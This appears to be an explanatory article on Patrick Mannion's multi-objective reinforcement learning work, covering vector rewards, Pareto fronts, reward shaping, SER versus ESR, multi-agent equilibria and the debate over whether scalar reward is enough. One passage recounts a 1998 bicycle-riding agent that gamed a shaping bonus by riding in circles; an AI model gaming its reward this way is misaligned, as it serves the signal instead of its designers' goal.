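# Patrick Mannion on multi-objective reinforcement learning and why scalar reward is not enough

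## Patrick Mannion's research and the idea of a vector reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent tries actions, gets feedback on the results, and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring it more reward. Usually the feedback is a scalar reward, meaning one number per step. Patrick Mannion, a computer scientist at the University of Galway in Ireland, works on multi-objective reinforcement learning, which deals with problems that a single number fits poorly because the agent has several conflicting aims. In 2022, he and eleven co-authors argued that a scalar reward is too poor a signal for general intelligence and too dangerous for AI that should serve human interests.

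Patrick Mannion came to multi-objective reinforcement learning from civil engineering. He completed his engineering degree in 2012 and a diploma in software development in 2013, both at the University of Galway, according to the university's *Dr Patrick Mannion*. He then took a doctorate in machine learning there. In his thesis, *Knowledge-Based Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mannion (2017) complained that most systems of learning agents optimise a single objective, although many real problems have several. He repeats this complaint throughout his later work. After two and a half years at Galway-Mayo Institute of Technology, he returned to the university as a lecturer in June 2019.

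In the summer of 2018 he visited Kagan Tumer's group at Oregon State University as a Fulbright scholar. According to Fulbright Ireland's *Patrick Mannion*, he planned to engineer reward functions that improve coordination between agents. He has been deputy editor of *The Knowledge Engineering Review* since 2020. He co-chaired the Adaptive and Learning Agents workshops in 2017, 2018 and 2019 and co-founded the Multi-Objective Decision Making workshops, which began in 2021. His University of Galway research profile lists him as chair of the organising committee for the 2025 edition. Nearly all of his research is joint work, and he did much of the early research with his thesis supervisors, Enda Howley and Jim Duggan.

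### Generators as learning agents

A power-station problem from those early years illustrates the field's basic terms. Ten generators have to meet electricity demand that changes hourly over a day. Burning fuel costs money and releases sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxide, and near the best schedules, cutting costs further means more pollution. Each generator also has a minimum and maximum output and a limit on how fast it can change its output. Engineers call this problem dynamic economic emissions dispatch. *Multi-objective dynamic dispatch optimisation using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which Mannion wrote with Karl Mason, Sam Devlin, Duggan and Howley, applied learning agents to it. A fuller 2018 study by Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, *Reward shaping for knowledge-based multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*, put an agent in charge of each of nine generators.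 The tenth, the "slack" generator, has no agent and supplies whatever power is still needed once the other nine have set their output.

Every hour an agent observes two things, the latest change in demand and its own generator's previous output, and picks one of 101 power levels. Its policy is its rule for making that pick in each situation. Reward then arrives, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the run, with later ones discounted by a factor γ per step. The study set γ to 0.75, so a reward four hours away counts for about a third of an immediate one. The agents learned by a standard method, Q-learning. An agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect after taking action a in state s, and corrects it after each step:

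Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α (0.1 in the study) sets the size of the correction. The agent tries a random action 5% of the time and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

In Q-learning the reward, r, is a single number, but dispatch produces three results an hour: fuel cost, emissions, and a penalty if the slack generator breaches its limits. A list like this, with one number for each objective, is a vector reward. Q-learning has to pick the best action, and the list alone doesn't determine whether a cheap, dirty action is better than an expensive, clean one. For that the agent needs a utility function, a rule that turns a list of results into one number for how good they are for the user. Combining the objectives into one number is called scalarisation,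 and the usual method is a weighted sum. Mannion and colleagues tried various settings to find a good balance, and used weights of 0.225 for cost, 0.275 for emissions and 0.5 for breaches. By choosing these weights, they decided how much money a pound of pollution was worth before the agents had learned anything.

### What a weighted sum cannot select

One might think this is only a matter of finding the right weights. It isn't, and a small example is enough to show why. Suppose there are two objectives, more is better on both, and three policies are available:

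- A returns (10, 0)
- B returns (0, 10)
- C returns (4, 4)

None of the three is simply worse than another. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy matches on every objective and beats on at least one, and A, B and C are all on it. (A policy returning (3, 3) would not be, since C beats it twice over.)

If the first objective has weight w, between 0 and 1, and the second has weight 1 − w, then policy A scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w), and C scores 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4. At w = 0.5, A and B both score 5, and at any other w one of them scores more than 5. The better of A and B therefore always beats C, so no choice of weights selects C.

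Yet somebody might well want C. Take a user whose utility is the smaller of the two numbers, as it might be for someone who needs both power and clean air and gets little from an abundance of one without the other. To this user A and B are each worth 0, and C is worth 4. (Tossing a coin between A and B is a further option, and its merits depend on whether the user judges single runs or averages.)

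C lies in a dent in the front, below the straight line from A to B. If C had returned (6, 6), it would have been above the line and scored highest for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

Designers often don't know the user's utility function in advance, so the natural response is to learn several policies and let the user choose. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024), which Mannion co-wrote, describes the target as a coverage set, a set of policies that contains a best one for every utility function the user might have. If all possible users rank policies by weighted sums, A and B alone form a coverage set. If the possible users also include the one who looks at the smaller number, the set must include C as well.

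Deep Sea Treasure, one of the field's test problems, has dents of this kind. An agent steers a submarine around a grid with ten treasures, and the deeper ones are worth more but take longer to reach. Each treasure corresponds to one policy on the Pareto front. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017) trained agents with 100 different weightings of time against treasure, but the agents learned only two of the ten policies. One goes for the nearest treasure, worth 1 and one move away, and the other for the farthest, worth 124 and 19 moves away. The treasure 14 moves away is worth 50, but it would have to be worth about 90 to lie on the straight line between those two extremes. When they changed the treasure values to remove the dents, raising this one from 50 to 116, the same method found all ten policies.

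The true Pareto front of the dispatch problem is unknown, so there is no way to tell how many good schedules a weighted sum misses. The 2018 paper acknowledges that weighted sums can miss good solutions and suggests trying other scalarisation functions.

### Reward designs for nine generators

Even with the weights settled, it is hard to tell which agents are responsible for a good or bad day, because nine of them act at once. Mannion and colleagues compared several ways of assigning credit.

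A local reward scores each agent on its own generator's cost and emissions. A global reward gives all nine the same score, for the whole system, including the penalty for breaches. This points everyone at the common goal, but an agent that made a bad choice still gets a good score if the other eight did well. A difference reward tries to strip that noise out. It is the global score minus the score the system would have had if this one agent had left its output where it was an hour earlier:

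D = G(what happened) − G(what would have happened without the agent's change)

Tumer, Mannion's later host in Oregon, was a co-author of the 2000 paper that the study credits with the idea.

The last option is potential-based shaping, which adds a hint to the global reward. The designers tried three hints. One pushed all nine generators towards high output, one pushed them all towards low output, and one pushed four towards low output and five towards high. They ran each design in 50 separate trials of 20,000 simulated days. The average daily results at the end of the trials are below, together with those of two earlier optimisation methods that do not use learning agents.

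| Method | Fuel cost ($ million) | Emissions (thousand lb) |
|---|---|---|
| Local reward | 4.11 | 2,883 |
| Global reward with "low" hint | 2.92 | 453 |
| Global reward | 2.76 | 391 |
| Global reward with "mixed" hint | 2.77 | 375 |
| Global reward with "high" hint | 2.72 | 368 |
| Difference reward | 2.66 | 333 |
| Particle swarm (2015) | 2.55 | 295 |
| Genetic algorithm (2008) | 2.52 | 310 |

The local reward performs very badly, producing seven times the emissions of the global one. Presumably each agent runs its own generator less and leaves the slack generator to carry the load, which the local reward has no term to penalise. The difference reward does best among the learning methods, cutting cost by 3.6% and emissions by 15% compared with the plain global reward.

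It doesn't beat the older methods, though. By the table's figures, the genetic algorithm's schedules cost 5.3% less (4.2% according to the paper's text) and pollute 6.8% less. The researchers argue for learning agents on the grounds that they can adapt while running. They tested this by making one randomly chosen generator fail halfway through training. The agents with difference rewards settled into a new stable schedule much sooner than the other agents. The older methods did not face the same test, so the experiment is better evidence for difference rewards over other reward designs than for learning over conventional optimisation.

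The same paper introduced a toy problem with a known Pareto front, in which tourists spread themselves over five sections of a beach. One objective measures how close each section is to its ideal crowd size, and the other measures how evenly each section mixes two types of tourist. With 50 tourists, there are 12 Pareto-optimal outcomes. Agents using difference rewards found all 12, agents given a hint to head for the middle section found 10, and agents using the plain global reward found none. With 100 tourists, agents using difference rewards found 16 of 19, and those using any other reward design found none.

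Difference rewards require knowing the exact formula for the global score and the state and action of every agent, and giving each agent its own feedback. Shaping requires only a designer with reasonable intuition. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the study.

### Why shaping leaves the Pareto front alone

Adding hints to a reward is risky. In a 1998 experiment, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and gave it extra reward for staying balanced. The agent learned to ride in circles, which earned more of the extra reward than reaching the goal did.

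Potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed in 1999, closes this loophole. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states that look promising. On moving from s to s′ the agent receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extras add up to

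[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁), and the next one subtracts it. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and each later term, so after H steps only γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀) remains. In an endless run, the term with γᴴ goes to zero. In a run that ends, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero, since otherwise policies that finish in different places would collect different amounts. Either way, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which the policy can't affect because it depends only on where the run starts.

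In 2017, Mannion and colleagues extended this to vector rewards. If each objective has its own potential, every policy's return on that objective shifts by the same constant. A policy that was ahead on cost therefore stays ahead by the same margin, and the same holds for emissions. Since the Pareto front depends only on such comparisons, it contains the same policies as before. As expected, the agents in their Deep Sea Treasure experiments ended with the same policies in every case, although a good potential sped learning up and a deliberately bad one slowed it down.

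With several agents the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The front stays put, but the agents may settle on a different point, because a group of learners can get stuck in any arrangement where no single agent gains by changing its policy alone. That is how the "low" hint could leave the generators worse off than no hint at all. In a version of the dispatch problem that ran without a break for 480,000 simulated hours, the "high" hint gave the lowest cost and the "mixed" hint the lowest emissions, so the choice of hint also tilted the balance between the objectives. (The labels need some caution. As both papers print the formulas, the "high" potential falls as output rises, which is the reverse of what the text describes.)

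Shaping can also change which policy an agent picks, depending on its utility function. A constant shift doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks policies, because every policy's score moves by the same amount, but it can change the ranking under other utility functions. For A, B and C, suppose the starting state has a potential of −5 on the first objective and 0 on the second. Shaping then adds 5 to every first number, and the returns become (15, 0), (5, 10) and (9, 4). All three policies are still on the Pareto front. But an agent that goes by the smaller number now scores them 0, 5 and 4, so it picks B, whose real return of (0, 10) is worth 0 to the user.

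A starting potential of zero would fix this toy case. Vamplew and colleagues raise the general problem that shaping may change the best policy when utility is non-linear. They suggest that it may be necessary to treat the shaping reward as a separate objective so that the agent can still work out the true utility.

### Traffic signals and home energy

Mannion worked on traffic lights before he worked on generators. In 2015, Mannion, Duggan and Howley published workshop papers on signal controllers that learn, and in 2016 they tested three learning algorithms on the task in *An Experimental Review of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*. Traffic control is an obvious use for more than one objective, and a second objective can help even a user who cares only about the first. Tim Brys and colleagues found in 2014, on a grid of four junctions, that agents rewarded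 with a weighted sum of delay and throughput achieved shorter delays than agents rewarded on delay alone. *Traffic Signal Control via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews newer work, which starts from much the same problem, that fixed timings cope badly with complex and changing traffic.

Mannion's recent energy research has moved from power stations to homes. In 2024 Lu, Mannion and Mason, in *A Meta-Learning Approach for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Sustainable Home Energy Management*, simulated a London house with solar panels, where an agent switched a water heater on or off each hour. Its two objectives were a low bill and heating between midnight and 8 a.m., which they call comfort. A policy that suits a dark January can fail in June, so their method detects such shifts in the weather and retrains on a small amount of new data. They report a 3.28% lower bill and 2.74%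 more comfort, with 96.71% less training data. Night electricity was less than half the daytime price, so the two objectives conflict less than they might, mostly when the panels supply free power by day. The method still ranks policies by weighted sums, so it would not offer the right policy to a household with C's kind of preference. Callaghan, Mason and Mannion (2025), in *Extending Evolution-Guided Policy Gradient Learning into the multi-objective domain*, work on how to search for policies. They combine ordinary reinforcement learning, which improves a policy step by step, with an evolutionary algorithm that keeps a varied population of policies spread along the Pareto front. On simulated movement tasks, this achieved up to 196.28% greater expected utility than earlier methods and up to 62.71% more hypervolume, a measure of how much of the space of possible results a set of policies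 matches or beats.

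## Judging single runs or the average of many

A policy rarely produces the same list of results every time. The weather changes, a generator fails, or the policy itself chooses partly at random. There are then two ways to score the policy with a utility function u. The scalarised expected returns (SER) average the returns over many runs first and apply u to the average:

SER = u(E[Σ γᵗrₜ])

The expected scalarised returns (ESR) apply u to each run's return first and average afterwards:

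ESR = E[u(Σ γᵗrₜ)]

Here rₜ is the vector reward at step t, γ is the discount factor, and E stands for the average over runs.

SER suits someone who will use a policy many times and cares about its overall performance. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, give the example of commuters who weigh cost against travel time. A commuter with flexible hours, a monthly travel budget and a need to be on time three days in four can make up for a slow journey today with a fast one tomorrow. ESR is the right measure for a commuter who must never be late, because a good average doesn't make up for one late arrival. Medical treatment is the clearest case for ESR, because the patient takes it once. For power stations, the choice depends on how emissions are regulated. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*,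 point out that a yearly cap lets clean days compensate for dirty ones, which calls for SER, while a fine for every day over the limit calls for ESR.

If u is a weighted sum, it makes no difference whether u is applied to each run or to the average, because weighting the average return gives the same number as averaging the weighted returns, w·E[R] = E[w·R]. Mannion and colleagues used a weighted sum for their generators, so they did not have to choose between the two.

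The two measures give different results for policies A, B and C when the user looks only at the smaller number. Suppose the agent tosses a coin at the start of each run and follows A on heads and B on tails.

| Policy | Average return | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B alone | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between A and B | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| C | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

The coin toss is better than C under SER, but C is better under ESR, because every run of the coin toss ends at (10, 0) or (0, 10), and both outcomes are worthless.

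So randomising can remove the need for C under SER. The average (5, 5) is better than (4, 4) on both objectives, so anyone who wants more of each will prefer the toss, whatever the shape of their utility function. C was on the Pareto front only while the agent had to stick to one of the three policies. This holds more generally, as *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2009 result that mixing policies that are each optimal under some weighted sum of the objectives is enough to construct every Pareto-optimal policy.

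Under ESR, tossing a coin between two policies never helps, because the result is the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the better one. C therefore has to stay in the coverage set, and an algorithm that finds only A and B would suit the flexible commuter but not the patient. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a similar early example, in which one policy averages 50% more than another on both objectives yet has a utility of zero in every run.

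ESR can favour the riskier option. Hayes and colleagues compare two lotteries for a user who values extremes and has utility x₁² + x₂². The first gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal chances. The second, riskier lottery gives (1, 3) nine times in ten and (10, 2) otherwise. The first scores higher under SER, by 18 to 12.02, but the second scores higher under ESR, by 19.4 to 19.

### Agents that have to remember their rewards

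Non-linear utility also breaks the method that trained the generators. Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into the reward the agent gets now and the best value it can reach afterwards:

V(s) = max E[r + γV(s′)]

An agent that follows this equation only looks ahead. It can ignore the rewards it has already collected, because they add the same amount to every option. With a non-linear u they no longer do:

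max E[u(past + future)] ≠ u(past) + max E[u(future)]

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) illustrates this with a two-step problem. In the first step, the agent receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) by chance. In the second, it chooses between (4, 0) and (0, 4). Its utility is again the smaller number. If the agent considers only the reward still to come, both choices have a utility of 0, so it has no reason to prefer either. If it remembers its first reward, it can choose the other one, for a total of (4, 4) and a utility of 4 in every run. If it doesn't remember, it ends half of all runs with (8, 0) or (0, 8), which have a utility of 0, and its average utility is 2.

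The usual fix is to include the running total of rewards in the state. The designer can then give the agent a scalar reward at each step equal to the increase in the utility of its total. Without discounting, these scalar rewards add up over a run to the utility of the final total minus that of the empty total at the start, so ordinary reinforcement learning works again. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, credit Cai and colleagues with converting ESR problems into scalar-reward problems in 2023. This matters for the reward hypothesis, the claim that maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward can express any goal. Including the running total makes the set of states much larger, since the same situation with a different total counts as a different state.

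Acting on a running total has another drawback, which Vamplew and Foale say earlier work had overlooked. The agent must keep receiving rewards for as long as it operates, even if it has stopped learning, whereas an ordinary agent needs none after training because it just follows its policy. Supplying rewards is easy in a video game or in online trading. It is harder for robots that fold clothes or handle liquids, whose training may depend on thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors and accelerometers that are missing where the robot ends up working.

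A deployed agent that can't see its rewards could use a model's predictions instead, but these don't show which reward it actually received. In the two-step problem, the model predicts the average of (4, 0) and (0, 4), which is (2, 2), so the agent has to guess and scores 2. Vamplew and Foale then add a different first action that leads to a certain total of (3, 3). An agent that will see its real rewards should ignore this action and score 4, while an agent that will have only predictions should take it and score 3. Designers therefore need to know before training whether the deployed agent will see its rewards. If it won't, they should train it on the predictions from the start.

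These are constructed examples, so they don't show how often the problem will arise in practice. It goes away in some settings, for instance where nothing is random and each state always comes with the same running total. (Even there, some algorithms use the total when they choose an action.)

### Comparing whole distributions

If the designer doesn't know the user's utility function, the agent has to learn a coverage set. Under ESR, the Pareto front may not be a coverage set, because it is based only on averages. Röpke and colleagues describe a patient who wants a treatment to be both effective and comfortable, and whose utility is the product of the two. A risky treatment gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chances, so it averages (0.5, 0.5). A steady treatment gives (0.45, 0.45) for certain. The steady treatment is worse on both averages, so it isn't on the Pareto front, but it gives the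 patient a utility of 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025, while the risky one always gives 0.

In their 2019 survey, Rădulescu and colleagues knew of no research on coverage sets under ESR. Conor Hayes took up the problem in a doctoral thesis at Galway, which Mannion supervised with Enda Howley and Diederik Roijers. Hayes compares the full distributions of returns. For a single objective, economists have long used first-order stochastic dominance, in which X dominates Y if X is at least as likely as Y to exceed any given threshold. With several objectives, let F(v) be the probability that a run ends at or below v on every objective. A policy X has ESR dominance over Y if F_X(v) ≤ F_Y(v) for every v and F_X(v) < F_Y(v) for at least one v. The policies that no other policy ESR-dominates form the ESR set.

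This keeps both treatments. At v = (0.45, 0.45), F is 0 for the risky treatment and 1 for the steady one, which favours the risky treatment. At v = (0, 1), F is 0.5 for the risky treatment and 0 for the steady one, which favours the steady treatment.

Hayes (2022), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning & Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns*, develops algorithms for both situations. When the utility function is known, the agent searches a tree of possible futures and scores complete runs. When it isn't, the agent learns a distribution of returns for each policy and discards dominated policies. One of the test problems is a version of the dispatch problem with renewable energy added.

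In 2023, Röpke and colleagues changed the dominance test so that X must also dominate Y on at least one objective taken by itself. The remaining policies form the distributional undominated set, which always includes the whole Pareto front. A further pruning step removes any policy that a mixture of others dominates. The researchers tested this on randomly generated problems with two objectives, five of each size, and ran 2,000 training episodes on each problem.

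| Problem size | Policies in the set | Share left after further pruning | Share on the Pareto front | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 states, 2 actions | 13 | 95.71% | 39.88% | 1 min 21 s |
| 10 states, 3 actions | 372 | 61.27% | 6.28% | 1 h 49 min |
| 15 states, 4 actions | 639 | 53.00% | 3.43% | 17 h 1 min |

In the largest problems, more than 96% of the candidate policies for an ESR user were missing from the Pareto front, though some of these may not be the best choice for any user. Even after the further pruning, over 300 policies remain, far too many for a patient to look through. The 17 hours is also a long time for a problem with 15 states.

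The method's guarantee is also narrower than the treatment example suggests. It covers only users whose utility satisfies ∂²u/∂x₁∂x₂ ≤ 0, which means that having more of one objective never makes the other more valuable. It doesn't cover the patient, whose utility x₁x₂ has a derivative of 1, or the user whose utility is the smaller of the two values. For such users, the method can discard the better policy. Suppose P returns (11, 0) or (0, 11) and Q returns (0, 0) or (10, 10), each with equal probability. The method discards Q because P dominates it by the 2023 definition, but the user who judges by the smaller value gets 0 from P and an average of 5 from Q.

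Work on ESR has increased since. The 2025 papers that Vamplew and Foale cite include one by Peng, Tian and Fain, which offers an approximation method with provable guarantees for non-linear preferences, and one by Chouaki and colleagues, which uses ESR to pursue fairness among cooperating agents.

In August 2026 Mertens and colleagues argued that SER and ESR may both be needed in the same problem. A toxic substance can do harm through a single large dose, a month's total, or the average over years. They simulated three workers of differing skill who share three toxic jobs over a 30-day month. Each worker contributes a utility that drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as their monthly dose passes a threshold of 400. The agent trained for ESR rotated the workers and kept all three near the threshold. The agent trained for SER protected the two more skilled workers and let the least experienced one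 take high doses.

The paper's own formulas count against reading this as evidence that ESR is fairer. Three workers exactly at the threshold score 0.5 each, or 1.5 in total. Leaving the least experienced worker on the most toxic job all month can keep the other two below 250, which scores nearly 2. Monthly totals vary little under a fixed schedule, so this unequal schedule also scores higher under ESR. The two agents used different learning algorithms, and the one trained for ESR probably missed the higher-scoring schedule. The argument about timescales doesn't depend on this result.

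### Whose utility counts when there are several agents

With several agents, it also matters whose utility the system should serve. The 2020 survey by Rădulescu, Mannion, Roijers and Ann Nowé sorts problems by rewards and utilities. Rewards are either shared, so that every agent receives the same vector, or individual. Utility can belong to the team or to each agent separately, or it can be a matter of social choice, where somebody outside weighs up what is good for everyone. This gives five cases, because individual rewards with a team utility don't form a separate case. Agents with different rewards end up with different utilities even if they share a utility function.

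| Rewards | Utility | Example | What counts as a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Team | A football team | A coverage set |
| Shared | Individual | Friends choosing a holiday | An equilibrium, stable coalitions, or a coverage set to negotiate over |
| Shared | Social choice | Traffic control that weighs pollution against fair waiting times | A mechanism |
| Individual | Individual | Commuters who pay their own fares | An equilibrium or stable coalitions |
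| Individual | Social choice | An auction | A mechanism |

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. In a correlated equilibrium, an outside device privately recommends an action to each agent, and no agent gains by disobeying. Coalitions are stable if nobody wants to break away from them. A mechanism is a system of payments that gives agents a reason to report their preferences honestly, so that the designer can aim for the best overall outcome.

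The friends all get the same beach, museums and bill, but they may still disagree because they value them differently. Ayumi Igarashi and Roijers showed that a group like this may have no stable way to divide into coalitions, even with only two objectives, weighted-sum utilities and almost identical weights. According to the survey, negotiations could then go on forever.

In October 2026, *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* described the combination of several agents and several objectives as still "comparatively under-explored". Its method uses a weighted sum, so the choice between SER and ESR doesn't arise.

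### A game with no equilibrium

For non-linear utilities the choice can decide whether an equilibrium exists at all. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020), in *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games*, prove this with a game for two players, who each choose left, middle or right at the same time. Both receive the same pair of numbers:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
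|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| **Middle** | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
| **Right** | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |

The row player (the "tilter") has utility x₁² + x₂², which is highest when x₁ and x₂ are unequal. The column player (the "balancer") has utility x₁x₂, which is highest when they are equal.

The table has a simple structure. Each player's action adds a fixed amount to the second number: 0 for left, 1 for middle and 2 for right. The first number is whatever remains of 4. A player who randomises adds some average amount between 0 and 2. Let a be the tilter's average amount and b the balancer's. The expected payoff is then (4 − a − b, a + b). If d = a + b − 2 measures how far this is from equality, the payoff is (2 − d, 2 + d), and under SER the utilities are

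- tilter: (2 − d)² + (2 + d)² = 8 + 2d²
- balancer: (2 − d)(2 + d) = 4 − d²

Suppose the expected payoff is unequal, so d isn't 0. The balancer then has a reason to change b to 2 − a, which always lies between 0 and 2, because this makes d zero and raises the balancer's utility to 4.

Now suppose d is 0, which gives the tilter 8. The tilter can make d equal to b − 2 by always playing left, or b by always playing right. Since b lies between 0 and 2, at least one of these values is 1 or more away from zero, and switching to it raises the tilter's utility to at least 10. So whether or not d is 0, one of the players can gain by changing policy, and there is no Nash equilibrium.

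The difficulty disappears under ESR because the players apply their utilities to each outcome before averaging, so every cell of the table becomes one number per player. For example, the cell (3, 1) becomes 10 for the tilter and 3 for the balancer. The result is an ordinary finite game, and John Nash proved that every such game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. In equilibrium here, the balancer always plays middle and the tilter plays left or right with equal chances. Every outcome is then (3, 1) or (1, 3), so the tilter gets 10 and the balancer gets 3. Neither gains by switching, since the tilter would get only 8 from middle and the balancer would average 2 from left or right.

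The same behaviour is unstable under SER, because (3, 1) and (1, 3) average to (2, 2), which is worth only 8 to the tilter. In an ordinary game, a player who finds two actions equally good can mix them without losing anything, and Nash's proof depends on this. Under SER, left and right are each worth 10 to the tilter against middle, but the tilter loses 2 by mixing them.

Rădulescu and colleagues also had learning agents play the game under SER, in 100 trials of 10,000 rounds each. The agents kept cycling among a few combinations of actions. A device that recommended actions to the players could stabilise their play. It recommended that the balancer play middle, and that the tilter play left three-quarters of the time and right the rest. When the players judged their expected payoff separately for each recommendation, neither gained by disobeying, and the agents returned to the recommended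 actions even after trying others. When they judged the average over all recommendations instead, the tilter could raise its utility from 8.5 to 10 by always playing left, and the agents drifted away from the recommendations.

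## The reply to "Reward Is Enough"

Mannion and his co-authors soon used the game without an equilibrium in a larger argument about whether a scalar reward is enough for intelligence. *Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, had proposed that it is. All four worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

Silver and colleagues hypothesise that every ability associated with intelligence can arise because it helps an agent get more reward. A squirrel that acts only to reduce its hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the hiding place. DeepMind's program AlphaZero received +1 for winning a game of Go, −1 for losing and nothing in between, yet it learned openings, tactics and endgames that researchers had previously treated as separate problems. They also think the choice of reward may not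 matter much. In a rich enough world, an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, use tools and persuade people to help.

They warn readers not to confuse this with the reward hypothesis, which Sutton put forward in 2004. The reward hypothesis holds that a scalar reward can express any goal, while "reward is enough" holds that pursuing some such reward in a complex world will produce the abilities associated with intelligence. Either could be true without the other. For example, the pebble collector might become intelligent even if no scalar reward can express the goal of justice.

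Silver and colleagues claim that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They also claim that multi-objective learning is a special case of maximising cumulative reward, and that solving this general problem will solve its special cases too.

### What the twelve authors argued

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) disputed both claims. Peter Vamplew of Federation University in Australia is the first of its twelve authors, and Mannion is the ninth. Vamplew and two of the others had already published a post, *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, in January 2022 without Mannion.

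They begin with weighted combinations, which can't select a policy like C that lies in a dent in the Pareto front. They add that some preferences can't be expressed as a single number at all. Under a lexicographic ordering, for example, the user compares options on the most important objective and looks at the next one only to break ties. A hospital might rank treatments by survival first and comfort second.

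To see why no single number can do this, suppose a function u gave every pair (x₁, x₂) a number in the right order. For each value of x₁, u(x₁, 1) would have to be higher than u(x₁, 0), leaving a gap between them. Gaps for different values of x₁ can't overlap, because the pair with the higher x₁ always ranks higher. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as values of x₁. But if x₁ can take any value in a continuous range, it has more possible values than there are fractions, so u can't exist.

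This is less of an obstacle in practice, because if an agent has only finitely many policies to choose from, a large enough weight on survival gives the same best policy as the lexicographic rule. But the designer has to know the problem to choose the weight, and no single weight is large enough for every problem.

The next argument is that separate rewards help an agent adapt to change. A self-driving car might be trained on a scalar reward that combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel. If the price of fuel then rises sharply, the designers have to write a new reward and retrain the car. A car that receives the four quantities separately could have learned policies for many weightings in advance, so it can update its utility function and switch to a suitable policy at once.

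Silver and colleagues have a partial answer, because in their framework an agent can learn from everything it observes, not only from its reward. The car can see its fuel gauge and learn to predict fuel use, so it doesn't have to relearn everything when the reward changes. Vamplew and colleagues note a similarity to successor features, a technique Silver helped develop, in which an agent predicts several features of the future separately and weights them afterwards. But that technique keeps the predictions separate, which lends some support to the group's practical advice. Feedback on each objective makes it easier to adapt, even if an agent can also adapt in other ways.

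Silver and colleagues treat multi-objective problems as a special case of maximising a scalar reward, and the twelve authors argue the reverse. A scalar is a list with one entry, so an agent built for lists can handle a scalar, while reducing a list to one number loses information. This is correct about the feedback an agent receives. But the agent still needs a utility function to choose between actions, and once it has one, Silver and colleagues can say that maximising this utility is the general problem.

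The authors also assess the abilities that Silver and colleagues list. They accept that a scalar reward is enough for knowledge and learning, and for imitation, and that it can produce the development and use of language and some kinds of generalisation, such as coping with unfamiliar states. They object that human language also involves conflicting aims, like persuading someone without losing their trust. This objection is weak, because an agent that maximises reward over a long period has a reason to preserve trust if it will need the other person later.

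On social intelligence, they cite the missing equilibria to show that games with several objectives differ fundamentally from games with one objective. The difference is real, but Silver and colleagues never defined social intelligence by equilibria. They treat other agents as part of the environment and argue that an agent can do better than it would at an equilibrium by exploiting their mistakes.

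### Five axioms for a scalar reward

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out exactly which goals a scalar reward can express. They treat a goal as a ranking of prospects. A prospect assigns a probability to each possible history, and a history is everything the agent observes and does. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express the ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms.

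| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good. |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. |
| Independence | Mixing X and Y with the same chance of the same third prospect doesn't change which is better. |
| Continuity | If Y ranks between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. |
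| Temporal indifference | Putting the same step before two futures only multiplies the strength of preference between them by a discount factor. |

Completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that any ranking with these properties is equivalent to ranking by the average of some utility u over histories. If the reward may depend on the whole history, these four properties are enough, because the designer can reward the agent with the change in utility at each step, as with the running total under ESR. Temporal indifference matters only if the reward must depend only on the latest step.

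A known utility function under ESR satisfies the four axioms because ESR already averages one number per history. It can violate temporal indifference, because the first reward can change which second reward is better, but including the running total in the state fixes this. A scalar reward can also lead an agent to choose policy C, because the reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. An agent that receives the smaller of its two totals as its reward at the end of each run will prefer C to A, B or a coin toss between them.

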